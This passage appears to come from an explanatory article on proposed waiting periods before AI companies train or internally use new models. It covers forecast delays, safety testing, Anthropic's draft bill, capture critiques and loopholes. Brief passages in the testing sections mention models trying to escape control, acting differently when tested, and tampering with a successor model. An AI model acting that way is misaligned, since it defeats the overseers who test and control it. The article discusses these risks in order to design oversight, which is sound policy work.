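|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before pretraining | Once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14 days before use in research | Every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90 days before use in research | Every new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

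The forecasting model treats progress as a loop in which better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. To set the pace of this loop, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to start from how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They then estimate how long the extra speed takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and one doubling would raise it to 1, making them twice as fast as without AI. They continue the calculation to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

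Pretraining is only one activity in this loop. Suppose, as an invented example, that the postponed model would have made Anthropic's research 7 per cent faster. Delaying it by 42 days would lose about three days of research. Researchers keep running small experiments during the delay, and the training run can use the results when it starts in January. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, its own progress would have slipped by much closer to six weeks.

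The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping researchers later, so the next one arrives later too. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one on hold.

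The two sets of results agree partly because they come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

The forecasts behind these estimates are very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It relies on a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in a similar model, about how quickly AI learns to judge whether a research result has real value. That change moves the date for automating nearly all white-collar work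 from June 2027 to February 2029, four times the longest delay in the table.

Errors in the date and the delay are connected, but not necessarily equal. A wait slows research only if the newest model is a better research assistant than the previous one. If AI contributes less to research than the AI Futures Project thinks, these waits would delay progress even less.

The figure of 2 to 3 days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its engineers fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the next model, the delay has prevented harm, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

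### What testers would have to finish

A waiting period can slow research even if nobody examines the model. It can keep a dangerous model from being used only if testers finish their work in time and reach somebody who can stop it.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this could work. During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, known as checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The hash would reveal a switch like the one at Tornado Cash, where members approved one piece of code and the attacker then replaced it.

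During the wait, testers would have to establish what the model can do, whether it tries to escape control, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

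Some problems take a long time to appear. annawang mentions those that arise when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on a long task or keeps memories. A test that gives the model a three-week project wouldn't fit into Anthropic's 14 days. In 60 days, testers could run it twice and have 18 days left for everything else. If the developer retrained the model to fix a fault, the new version would have a different hash and need a new waiting period.

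Testers could save time by following the model through training, so that they know where to look when the waiting period begins. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version is too late in any case, because a harmful model might already have tampered with its successor during internal use.

If the tests are unfinished when the waiting period ends, the expiry rule matters as much as it did for the FBI's check on Dylann Roof. Amodei's outline would let an agency extend the wait, but if the agency did nothing, the company could start using the model for research without an answer.

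### Who could block a model

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have made blocking a model much harder than the November outline suggests. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) for the bill. For Amodei's views, it uses the passages that Lifland and Mowshowitz quote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

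| | October bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | A judge in Washington, DC | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Outside testers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, and whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
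| State laws | The bill overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

The October bill also covered only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have had 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

The requirement that a risk be imminent works much better for a model that could help someone make a weapon as soon as it is on sale than for a model that does research. A research model might threaten nobody this month but help to build a model that is dangerous next year, and by then the government would have missed its best chance to intervene. But a looser standard gives officials more room to block a harmless model for poor reasons. Amodei wants a defined process partly to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

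Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the October bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim also calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic first defended its proposals as sensible, then said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Amodei's November text is an early outline of principles, so it doesn't settle how a court or agency would apply them.

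### Too weak, or too convenient for Anthropic

Supporters of a compulsory wait argue that no company wants to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say each company is under intense pressure not to do so, and ask the US government to help develop ways to pace the whole field. A law would at least make the American companies wait together.

Some critics distrust the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), responding in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's earlier essay in September, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose rules Amodei wants to help write. This is close to a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn that accusation before.

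The charge fits the October bill better than it fits the proposed wait. The bill would benefit AI companies by letting them pay their own evaluators and escape some state laws. A wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt any company that has a much stronger model ready to use, as Anthropic often does.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects auditors who can block a model to be captured. If a company must persuade auditors that a model is safe before using it, the auditors will have no reliable way to judge the argument and will be under great pressure to accept it. Dangerous models would then be used with official approval. A fixed wait is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the model is safe.

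Others mainly object that the waits are too short. Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day proposal a good first step but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause on the grounds that AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz doubts that last point and considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

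### Ways around the wait

A rule that covered only public releases would miss much of the risk, because companies use stronger models internally than they sell. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for AI research. Amodei's waiting period also covers internal research, but somebody has to decide what counts as improving a future model. If a model still in its waiting period fixes the software that filters training data, it contributes slightly to the next model, and Amodei describes such work as mundane.

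A company could also avoid the wait by improving a model in many steps, each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, much as merger rules count the shares a buyer already owns. The proposal also has an emergency exception, for example to let a repaired model counter a harmful one already causing damage. The auditor would decide whether to grant it, so the developer couldn't skip the wait by declaring an emergency itself, as a US president can with arms sales.

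Research with older models and small experiments can both continue during any of these waits. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. The cap would slow small experiments as well as large ones and take effect immediately. They expect a wait to have more lasting benefits, but would ideally use both.

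The hardest gap to close is that a waiting period may not cover rival developers. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic's voluntary waits don't slow Google DeepMind. A US law could cover both companies but not their Chinese competitors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait could use up 3.5 to 5 months of that lead, so an agency that kept lengthening the wait might soon need China to agree to one as well.
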